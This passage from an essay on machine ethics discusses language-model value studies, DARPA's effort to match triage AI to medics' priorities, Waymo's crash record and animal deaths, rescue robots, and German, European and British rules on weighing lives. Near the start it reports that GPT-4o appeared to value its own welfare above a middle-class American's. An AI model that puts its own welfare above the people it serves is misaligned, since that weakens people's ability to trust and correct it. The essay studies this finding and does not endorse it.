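Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for values underlying models' individual answers. They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then scored each outcome so that the scores predicted the choices as well as possible. From these scores they calculated exchange rates, meaning how many lives in one group a model treats as equal to one life in another. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, appeared to treat roughly ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life, and to value its own welfare above that of a middle-class American.

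A much smaller imbalance would change the choice in the burning store. Room B offers 1.2 survivors on average and Room A offers 0.9, so the robot goes to Ana in Room A if her life counts for over a third more than each of the others'. If Ana were Japanese and the others American, an exchange rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life would give Room A a score of 9 and Room B a score of 1.2.

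There is some reason to doubt that the model would act on such a rate. Like the Moral Machine, the method forces a choice, so a model with a slight but consistent preference can look strongly biased. The exchange rate also depends on how scores rise with the number of lives. If a model's score rises by one point each time the number of lives is multiplied by ten, a one-point gap between two nationalities becomes an exchange rate of ten to one. The score would then also rise as much from 1 to 10 lives as from 1,000 to 10,000, which no utilitarian would accept. Even so, a designer who plans to put a language model in charge of a rescue robot has good reason to run this test first, and to repeat it with an option to treat the groups equally.

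A short instruction can have a larger effect than any of these biases. *ALIGN* (2025) presents software for adjusting a language model's decisions. In one example, a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief both need treatment, and the thief's injuries are worse. The unadjusted model treats the thief first. When the user sets it to give weight to moral desert, it treats the other person first and explains that this patient has more "moral merit". Changing one line also reversed the behaviour of Vanderelst and Winfield's robots, but in *ALIGN* the change is in ordinary language and the model justifies its choice.

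All of these studies used models that are now well behind the best available, so the preferences they found may be out of date. The same methods can still be used on newer models.

### Matching a machine to a medic

ALIGN's triage example is part of a wider effort to give machines the values of particular people. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) had introduced triage scenarios for this purpose, with attributes including fairness, risk aversion and "protocol focus", the tendency to follow a rule even when doing so seems wasteful. The scenarios' developers chose the attributes partly through interviews with triage experts.

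The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, has pursued the idea furthest through a programme called In the Moment. *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (DARPA, 2023) says the programme concerns decisions on which trusted experts disagree and no answer is correct. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust, for the programme's purposes, as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to a machine. The hypothesis is that people will delegate more readily to a machine that shares their priorities.

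Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes how one of the programme's contractors built such a machine. When the machine chooses a patient, its language model only rates how strongly each option reflects each attribute. A simple formula then selects the option whose ratings are closest to those of the person the machine is copying.

Suppose a medic scores 0.8 for prioritizing blameless patients and 0.2 for prioritizing their own unit. Treating an injured bystander rates 0.9 and 0.1 on these two attributes, and treating a comrade who caused the explosion rates 0.1 and 0.9. If the formula adds up the differences, the bystander is 0.2 away from the medic's scores (0.1 + 0.1) and the comrade is 1.4 away (0.7 + 0.7), so the machine treats the bystander. The severity of the injuries affects this calculation only if it is one of the attributes.

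*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports the programme's main results with medics. The researchers measured four attributes.

| Attribute | What a high score means |
|---|---|
| Merit focus | The medic gives priority according to patients' moral responsibility for the situation |
| Affiliation focus | The medic gives priority to patients with closer ties to the medic's own unit |
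| Personal safety | The medic puts their own safety first when triage is dangerous |
| Search or stay | The medic looks for more casualties instead of treating those already found |

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics, and reported results for 64. Each participant first completed scenarios that measured the attributes. They then saw the decisions of several AI systems and rated how much they trusted each. The systems included one matched to the participant's own scores, one chosen to differ from those scores, and an unadjusted baseline. Finally, participants had to choose which of two systems they would delegate to.

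Participants trusted a system more when its decisions were closer to their own. The correlation was 0.22 when the systems varied on one attribute and 0.23 when they varied on several. A correlation of this size means that alignment accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. But when participants had to choose between the aligned system and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. Kitware's stated target for the second phase of the programme was to raise this figure from 60% to 85%.

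The two results are compatible. A person who trusts one system only slightly more than another will still pick it whenever they have to choose between them. The 85% shows that the preference was consistent, but not that it was strong. It also doesn't measure how many people would rather have made the decision themselves, since they could only choose between two machines.

Participants' scores also predicted their behavior in virtual reality, including the order in which they treated patients and whom they chose to evacuate. This supports the claim that the attributes measure something real about a medic's decisions, but it does not show that patients did better when the medic and the machine agreed.

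Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran trials with the same methods in October 2025, at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* (March 2026) reports that the trials covered patients' potential quality of life and lifespan as well as merit and affiliation. Medics first responded to scenarios at a desk and then worked in virtual reality. They reviewed the decisions of a lead "medic" whose priorities did or did not match their own and said whether they would delegate to that medic, learning only afterwards that it was an AI.

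Dstl's account describes the design but reports no results. Concealing the AI prevented opinions about machines in general from influencing the answers, but it also meant that the trials measured trust in an apparent human colleague. A medic who would delegate to a like-minded human might still refuse to delegate to a machine that made the same choices.

### Whether the medic's values are the right ones to copy

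There is a reasonable case for matching a machine's priorities to those of its user. If no answer is correct and a medic would have been entitled to decide, the patients seem to lose nothing if a machine decides as the medic would have. The medic can also predict what the machine will do. Hutler and colleagues' Partnership Principle requires grounds to believe that a robot will keep to its user's obligations, and shared priorities provide some grounds for believing this.

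However, the principle concerns a medic's obligations, and a medic's preferences can conflict with these. Under the laws of war, only urgent medical reasons may decide the order of treatment. A machine that copied a medic's loyalty to their own unit could therefore be perfectly aligned with the medic and still act wrongly. A medic might also delegate more readily to a machine that favours the unit, while the people it harms, such as wounded civilians, would have every reason to trust it less.

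How many deaths result from considering blame and unit depends on whether they settle only close cases or can override medical need. Suppose an attacker will certainly die without immediate treatment, and the attacker's victim has a 5% risk of dying if the medic treats the attacker first. Treating the attacker first leads to 0.05 deaths on average. Treating the victim first because the attacker is to blame leads to one death, which is 0.95 more on average. If both patients have the same injuries and prospects, giving priority to the victim doesn't increase the average number of deaths. In Dstl's example of affiliation, the injuries are comparable, but in the ALIGN example the model treats the less seriously injured patient first.

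Someone who thinks that people responsible for a danger have a weaker claim to rescue could defend using merit to settle close cases. But a medic arriving at an explosion rarely knows who caused it, and a machine that relies on the medic's first impression cannot correct a mistake later. Affiliation is harder to defend, even in close cases. A soldier's bond with comrades may give the soldier a reason to help them first, but the machine has no comrades and could settle a tie at random without favouring anyone.

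Of the other two attributes, personal safety should not transfer to a robot, which has no life to protect (unless it is sentient), so copying a cautious medic would make it hold back for no good reason. The other attribute, whether to search for more casualties, depends partly on facts such as how many people are still missing and how quickly the known patients are getting worse, so a machine with better information than the medic should sometimes choose differently from the medic.

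*In the Moment* also focuses on shared priorities, although a medic has other reasons to trust a colleague. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that whether it is rational to delegate to an agent depends on its values, the accuracy of its beliefs and the actions it can take. Trusting an agent with every possible problem requires almost perfectly matched values, but trusting it with a particular task can make sense even when its values differ considerably. A medic should probably choose a machine that ranks patients a little differently but misses one in ten internal injuries over one that shares the medic's priorities but misses three in ten.

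### Preferences as evidence about right action

Surveys are useful for predicting what people will accept. Awad and colleagues argue that even if ethicists agreed on how driverless cars should behave, their agreement would be useless if the public rejected it and kept using ordinary cars. Because a rule that people reject may save nobody, designers have a practical reason to consider public opinion even when they think it is mistaken.

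The claim that opinion is also evidence about what is right is more controversial. Moral philosophers rely on judgements about cases too, and a judgement shared by millions of people seems at least as good a starting point as one shared by a few philosophers. But its value depends on what produces it. An answer may change because someone imagines being the passenger, or because the word "kill" appears in two options but not in the third, and neither has any bearing on which victim the car should spare.

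By this standard, the preference for saving more people has better support than the preference for saving the young. It appears in the Moral Machine's scenarios, on its sliders and in Bigman and Gray's study, where the number of people was the only feature on which most people did not want equal treatment. This consistency does not prove that the number of people saved should matter, and it would be unlikely to persuade Taurek, who knew most people disagreed with him. Large majorities have agreed on serious injustices, and the people who would lose under a rule may always be a minority.

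Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2023), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences in the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars*, criticise both the design of such surveys and attempts to turn their results directly into regulation, but conclude that empirical work still has an important role. One proposal, which *Goodness behind a wheel* describes as a "hybrid" method, combines ordinary people's intuitions with expert judgement. This seems sensible when the experts have to give reasons, such as why a rule should follow the public's preference for saving more people but ignore its preference for saving executives over homeless people. Someone must also decide who counts as an expert, which is partly a political question.

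A language model's preferences are weaker evidence than a survey of people. The model learned from human writing, and a company then trained it to give answers that the company and its users liked. If it favours the larger group, that preference may only reflect the opinions in its training data. Because the models learned from much of the same text, agreement among 52 of them does not amount to 52 independent judgements.

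## Machines in service and the rules they are under

Driverless taxis and rescue robots already work among people, so researchers can study what they do as well as what people want them to do. Many times a second, a taxi decides how fast to go, how much room to leave and whether to brake, with no information about whether a pedestrian is an executive or homeless. A robot at a disaster decides where to look and whose injuries to report first.

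### Whether a car ever chooses a victim

In 2016 Andrew Chatham, then an engineer on the Google project that became Waymo, told the *Guardian* that its cars had never had to choose between two victims. He thought that a car in an emergency should almost always brake hard, and that a car facing such a choice would usually have made a mistake a couple of seconds earlier.

The usual reply is that the car distributes the risk during those earlier seconds. Suppose a car overtakes a cyclist while a lorry is coming the other way. Leaving the cyclist more room brings the car's passenger closer to the lorry. The risks in the table are invented.

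| Room left for the cyclist | Cyclist's risk of death | Passenger's risk of death | Deaths in ten billion such passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 3 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million | 300 cyclists, 100 passengers |
| 1.5 metres | 1 in 100 million | 2 in 100 million | 100 cyclists, 200 passengers |

Whoever sets the gap shifts deaths between cyclists and passengers, even though the car never selects a particular person to harm. A utilitarian would choose the wider gap because it saves 100 lives. An ex ante contractualist would agree, since the cyclist's complaint against the narrow gap is twice as strong as the passenger's complaint against the wide one. A company whose customers are all passengers has some reason to prefer the narrow gap.

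Speed limits inside the software work in the same way, except that passengers give up time for a pedestrian's safety instead of accepting risk. The software can therefore favour one person over another even if no car weighs them against each other in an emergency, and Chatham may well be right that none does.

### The crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, publishes a running comparison between its cars and human drivers. By the end of June 2026 the cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The figures in the comparison are rounded, and those for human drivers are estimates of what they would have done over the same distance on similar streets.

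| Type of crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Anyone injured | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Pedestrian crash with an injury | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist crash with an injury | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle crash with an injury | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| One vehicle hits the back of another, with an injury | 169 | 88 | −48% |

These figures include every crash, whoever caused it. About a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raised the injury figures for human drivers to allow for this.

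Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, supports it. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places. Companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, so the researchers read each account and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers overall. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

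*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) also reports that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. Teoh and colleagues doubt that anyone can keep reading the accounts by hand as fleets grow. They could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors because only Waymo publishes its mileage, which other companies don't have to do.

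Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths because it has not driven far enough. In the United States, a little over one person dies for every 100 million miles of driving. At that rate, about three people would die over Waymo's whole distance, and a difference of one or two could easily be chance.

The most important result for trade-offs is that every group of road users in the table does better. Patrick Lin imagined driverless cars that save many people and kill others who would otherwise have lived. If the risk to each group falls, nobody has a complaint beforehand, and someone who refuses to add up losses across people can welcome the cars as readily as a utilitarian can. But this holds only for the groups in the table. The cars could be safer for pedestrians on average and more dangerous for people in wheelchairs, and the table would not show it.

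The record also cannot show whether the cars spare the larger number of people. Federal crash reports give only the worst injury in each crash, so a crash that seriously injures four people is recorded at the same severity as a crash that seriously injures one.

### A dog, a cat and a duck

Animal deaths are among the few cases in which outsiders know roughly what a driverless car did and can ask why. In each case, the car may have failed to detect the animal, or its software may have detected the animal but given it little weight.

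On May 21, 2023, a small dog ran out from behind a parked vehicle in San Francisco, and a Waymo car killed it. Guzman (2023), in *A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a ‘small dog’*, reports Waymo's statement that the car correctly identified the dog but "was not able to avoid contact". The car was driving itself at about 23 mph, and a test driver in the front seat said the dog had been impossible to see. Waymo then simulated the crash with a model of an always attentive driver in place of its software, and concluded that the crash was unavoidable.

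The car therefore seems to have detected the dog, though perhaps too late. At 23 mph, a car braking hard needs about 7.5 metres to stop, even if the brakes act instantly. If the dog appeared closer than that, the car could not have stopped in time, whatever priority its designers gave to dogs. But CarAdvice's *Autonomous car kills dog in San Francisco* reports that neither the car nor the test driver braked, and even late braking would have made the impact less severe.

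A Waymo car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit a child outside an elementary school in January 2026, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Slowing that much removes nearly 90% of the energy of the impact. This doesn't prove that the software brakes harder for children than for dogs, because the child may have been visible for longer.

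Waymo could test whether its car gives less weight to animals than to people by rerunning the dog's crash in simulation with a toddler in the dog's place. If the car braked only for the toddler, the difference would come from that weighting or from a different prediction of how each would move, which the simulation could hold fixed. Comparing the car with an attentive human driver shows only whether the car did worse than that driver would have. There can also be a good reason to brake less hard for a dog, because sudden braking endangers people in the car behind. Rear-end crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes.

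KitKat, a cat who lived in a San Francisco liquor store, died under a Waymo car on October 27, 2025. Mission Local (2025), a neighbourhood news site, quoted Waymo as saying that the cat had "darted" under the car as it was pulling away. But witnesses said KitKat had sat in front of the car for about seven seconds before going under it. Footage from the store's cameras, which Mission Local (2025) described that December, supported the witnesses. The cat was under the car for about 25 seconds. A woman crouched by the front tyre, trying to get him out, and the car drove off within seconds of her stepping back.

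Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Mission Local that the cars lack "object permanence". In her account, the car lost track of the cat once it was out of sight, though a driver who had watched it go under the car would have known it was still there. *Waymo Autonomous Vehicles Involved in Animal Deaths and Safety Concerns* (2025), from an incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, also attributes the death to a failure to detect the cat under the car. Waymo has not confirmed either explanation.

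If the car's software had registered that a cat might be underneath, even a very small weight on the cat's life would have been enough reason to wait. One of the estimates for the site dog put its loss at the equivalent of 2.64 human years, or 83 million seconds. Suppose KitKat stood to lose as much. Waiting half a minute would take at most 60 seconds in total from the two passengers, so it is worthwhile if the chance of killing the cat is higher than about one in 1.4 million. So either the car had lost track of the cat, or its software gave cats practically no weight. The first seems likelier, and is also more worrying, because a car that loses track of a cat could lose track of a child who has crawled after a ball.

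The woman by the tyre was another clue that the car missed. People rarely reach under a stationary car for no reason, and a human driver would probably have got out to look. Waymo's cars can contact a remote employee for help with unusual situations, but the company has not said whether this one did.

The third death is the hardest to explain. On March 31, 2026, an Avride test car killed a duck beside her nest in Austin, Texas. In Axios' *Residents say self-driving car killed duck in Mueller* (2026), a resident says the car neither slowed down nor stopped after hitting the duck. He also says it had just run a stop sign, which Avride denies. The human safety driver behind the wheel did not prevent the death either. Audacy's *Avride reroutes self-driving cars after killing duck near park in Austin* adds that the company stopped testing on the nearby roads, gave its safety drivers new guidance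 and began looking for a technical fix.

In its statements, Avride did not say whether the car detected the duck, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the car failed to see her or saw her and classed her as something it could drive over. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, opened an investigation of Avride's cars in May 2026, after crashes in which they changed lanes into other vehicles or failed to avoid objects. The recall notice that followed, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059*, describes software that may make inaccurate sideways movements "with high confidence". That makes a technical fault in the duck's case more plausible, but steering wrongly is a different fault from failing to slow down for a bird.

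According to Guessing Headlights' *An Autonomous Vehicle Killed a Beloved Duck in Austin*, Avride replayed the scene and tested whether possible fixes would create new dangers. Any fix involves judging how much weight to give an animal's safety, as well as how well the car can perceive the animal. A car that brakes hard for every bird will eventually injure someone in the vehicle behind, so an engineer has to decide how large an animal must be, or how likely to stay put, before the car brakes for it.

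### What incident records leave out

Official forms already imply a view about moral status. Guzman notes that California's report on the dog listed it under property damage. Platform Aeronaut's copy of the federal report, *NHTSA SGO crash report*, has the label "No Injuries Reported" above an account of the dog's death. By contrast, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1678* lists the nesting duck among those harmed. Waymo's published safety figures count only injuries to people, so all of them could improve even if its cars killed more animals.

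These records also depend on somebody noticing the death. Neighbours knew KitKat and the duck, and both deaths made the news. A driverless car that kills an unknown cat at four in the morning may leave no record, and human drivers rarely report such deaths. Nobody can therefore say whether driverless cars kill more or fewer animals per mile than human drivers do.

Even when the victims are human, a crash report describes where the car was and what it hit, but not the other paths its software evaluated or how much harm it predicted from each. Two cars can have identical reports even if one gave priority to its passenger and accepted a greater risk to a cyclist, while the other gave priority to the cyclist but misjudged the distance. If a car swerves away from a child and towards a cyclist and misses both, it has traded one person's risk against the other's, but there is no crash to report.

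Companies could publish more, including what a car detected, the alternatives it compared and the risk it predicted for each person under each alternative. They could also publish simulations that repeat a crash with one detail changed, such as a passenger on board instead of an empty car. An empty taxi, like a rescue robot, has nobody inside to protect, so it could reasonably accept more damage to itself to avoid hurting a pedestrian. No company has disclosed whether its software makes this distinction.

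### Robots that find and rank casualties

Robots in disaster work have a shorter record, most of it from exercises. The largest is DARPA's Triage Challenge, a three-year competition. Teams send drones and ground robots into simulated disasters, such as an explosion or a plane crash, to find casualties and assess their injuries from a distance. In a second contest, for software alone, teams use medical data to predict which patients will need urgent treatment.

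DARPA let teams it funded compete alongside self-funded teams. The University of Maryland's *UMD’s Team RoboScout Delivers Again* reports that the university's team, RoboScout, came second among the robot teams in 2025. eWeek's *Inside DARPA’s High-Stakes Challenge to Build Life-Saving Robots* reports that the final was scheduled for November 2026 and was to have the harshest conditions of the competition's three years.

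Kimberly Elenberg, who led a rival team from Carnegie Mellon University, explained the division of labour between robots and medics in an interview that eWeek quotes. There are too few responders for a mass-casualty incident, so the robots find people, estimate who is most at risk and work out how responders can reach them. Medics still examine the casualties by hand, provide all treatment and decide whom to evacuate.

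RoboScout's system "prioritizes which victims need help first", according to the University of Maryland's *Media Coverage* page. A medic with forty casualties will usually start with the person at the top of the list, so the system's ranking usually determines who is treated first. Someone had to choose how readily the system classifies a casualty as urgent, and the best setting isn't obvious. Suppose 100 people are hurt and ten of them have severe internal bleeding that will kill them in half an hour. Two medics each need five minutes per patient, so they can see twelve people in that time.

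| How readily the robots call a casualty urgent | Bleeding patients on the urgent list | Others on the list | Bleeding patients the medics reach in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readily | 9 | 36 | 2.4 on average |
| Reluctantly | 6 | 4 | 6 |

In this example, whose numbers are invented, the more sensitive setting finds more of the dying but saves fewer of them, because the medics spend most of their time on people who could have waited. A utilitarian would choose the reluctant setting. That setting leaves four bleeding patients off the list. The sensitive setting would have listed three of them, though a medic would have had only about a one-in-four chance of reaching them before they died. With ten medics, the sensitive setting would save nine people and the reluctant setting six, so the setting should depend on how many medics are coming.

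The way a drone searches also affects who gets priority. It covers open ground quickly, so people under a collapsed roof tend to appear on the list later than people in the car park, however badly they are hurt. This can happen without any designer preferring the people outside. It resembles the case of the simulated robot whose errand kept putting the same person out of reach.

*Exploring the Ethical Landscape of Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue* (Harbers and colleagues, 2017) describes workshops held with rescue workers to identify values that these robots could bring into conflict. A later review, *Ethical concerns in rescue robotics* (Battistuzzi, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa, 2021), sorts the concerns in the literature into seven areas: fairness and discrimination, false or excessive expectations, the replacement of workers, privacy, responsibility, safety, and trust.

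Few of these are about whom to save, which may fairly reflect the work. A crew that expects too much of a robot may not search a room it has marked as empty, and anyone the robot missed there will die even though nobody chose between victims. But responsibility and fairness bear directly on the ranking of patients. If a medic follows a machine's list and a patient at the bottom dies, the medic can blame the machine for the ranking, and its manufacturer can reply that the medic made the decision.

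Competition scores cannot show how well the robots would work in a real disaster. The exercises test whether a machine can find and assess people. Organisers can score its assessments exactly because they know which actors are playing the dying, but no patient gets worse because a medic went elsewhere. No one has yet measured how many more people survive when these machines are used.

### German rules on weighing lives

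German law is the most explicit about choosing between victims. The federal ethics commission declined in 2017 to standardise genuine dilemmas, but it did issue rules about them. Its ninth rule prohibits distinguishing between possible victims by personal features, such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but states that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Under the same rule, those who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who do not.

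The difference between judging a choice beforehand and judging it afterwards partly resolves the apparent contradiction between forbidding anyone to offset victims and allowing programs that reduce their number. Before anyone knows who will be in the road, a program that reduces injuries lowers nearly everyone's risk, so each person has reason to accept it. Once particular people are in danger, nobody may kill one of them to save the others. Applied to the fire, the same principles would probably allow a general policy of going to Room B but forbid shutting the fire door on Ana.

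The same software applies the general policy and controls the car in a particular crash. A car programmed to reduce injuries overall will eventually hit one person instead of two. The rule seems to permit the program but forbid that choice. Taurek would have considered the prohibition more important, whereas a utilitarian would emphasize the permission.

Parliament then amended the Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless cars in approved areas. Section 1e requires such a car to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions. The system must aim to avoid and reduce harm. If it cannot avoid harm and must choose between different legally protected interests, it must take account of their importance and give human life the highest priority. If every option endangers a human life, it must not weigh the lives further by personal characteristics.

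The third condition rules out the version of utilitarianism that counts years of life, since that requires an estimate of age. It also rules out the strong preference for sparing the young that visitors to the Moral Machine expressed. The section does not mention numbers, and being one of two people is not a personal characteristic, so the wording neither requires a car to spare the larger group nor forbids it. German constitutional law suggests caution about allowing cars to do so. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, innocent passengers included, to save people on the ground.

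Another gap in the rules is whether a car may use age to predict injuries rather than to value lives. Suppose a car must endanger one of two pedestrians, and the same impact would kill a 25-year-old in 5% of cases and an 80-year-old in 20%. A utilitarian counting lives would have the car turn towards the younger person. If the law forbids any use of age, the car has to treat the impacts as equally dangerous. Choosing at random would then kill 12.5 people on average in a hundred such crashes, compared with five if the car always turned towards the younger person. If the law allows age as evidence of fragility, cars would systematically favour the old over the young. Both readings treat people equally in some sense. It is also unclear whether crossing against a red light counts as a personal characteristic.

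The rules come close to ranking people strictly above animals. The commission's seventh rule would have the software accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to a person. Taken literally, this means accepting harm to any number of dogs to prevent one person's sprained wrist, which puts people further above animals than Kagan's hierarchy does, and much further than Singer does. The rule doesn't cover KitKat's case, because no person was at risk and the only competing consideration was a short delay.

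### European and British safety standards

An independent group advising the European Commission, chaired by Jean-François Bonnefon, took up the argument about speeds and distances in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), which made twenty non-binding recommendations. The group doubted that anyone could regulate exactly what a car does in an unavoidable crash, and proposed judging the car by how it distributes risk at all times. It would count a car's behaviour in a crash as ethical if that behaviour followed from a continuous effort to make roads safer and reduce inequalities between road users.

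The report also sets two minimum conditions. Driverless cars should not increase total physical harm compared with ordinary driving, and no category of road user, such as cyclists or pedestrians, should face a greater risk than before. The first condition limits total harm, as a utilitarian would want. The second rules out making any category less safe even if total harm falls, which fits a person-affecting view better. A fleet that saved 500 passengers a year and killed 50 additional cyclists would meet only the first condition. On the figures above, Waymo's cars meet both.

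Individuals can still lose within a category. If the cars made cycling safer in the city centre but more dangerous in the suburbs, cyclists as a group could be safer while a particular commuter faced more risk every day. The report doesn't specify how much total safety a designer may give up for equality, though the Munich risk planner could not choose a path without that number. In the invented overtaking example, the wider gap reduces the risk to cyclists, who are more vulnerable, but increases it for passengers. The report's concern for vulnerable road users supports this, but only if the passengers' risk stays below what it was in ordinary cars.

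Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles. These must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads in Great Britain safer with them than without. The Act does not address the subject of victims. It moves responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives from the person inside to the company behind it, so someone the vehicle injures knows whom to sue.

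Careful and competent drivers set a demanding standard because they are safer than the average driver in Waymo's comparison, which includes drunk and sleepy drivers. The standard works much like the default action in Richens and colleagues' definition of harm. But it gives little guidance in a dilemma, because careful and competent drivers disagree about what to do and rarely have time to act. The second aim concerns total harm. Lin's imaginary cars, which save 20,000 people and kill 4,000 others, would easily meet it, and the aim itself gives the 4,000 no special claim.

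The law can treat animals arbitrarily. Under Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988, a driver who injures a dog, goat or donkey must stop, but the requirement does not cover cats. A car programmed to do only what this law requires would stop after hitting the San Francisco dog but not after hitting KitKat.

### Rules for autonomous weapons

International rules for machines meant to kill are at a much earlier stage. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (*The Science Diplomat*, November 2026) reports that governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting the rules. Experts have two years to produce a text, and the governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding.

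The existing laws of war apply in the meantime, and they combine two moral views. Nobody may deliberately attack civilians, whatever the benefit. This ban is based on the victim's status, so delegating the attack to a machine does not lift it. An attack that would kill civilians as a side effect is illegal if the expected harm to them would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

"Excessive" has no numerical definition, so commanders have to judge it case by case. A weapon that selects its own targets needs a more definite limit, such as a maximum number of civilian deaths for each kind of target. Whoever enters that figure makes the comparison in advance, for attacks whose victims and circumstances they cannot know. The drafters could require a person to approve each attack, but the weapon would then no longer be autonomous in the sense used here. Otherwise, they will have to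 say who may set the figure and whether anyone outside the armed forces may see it.
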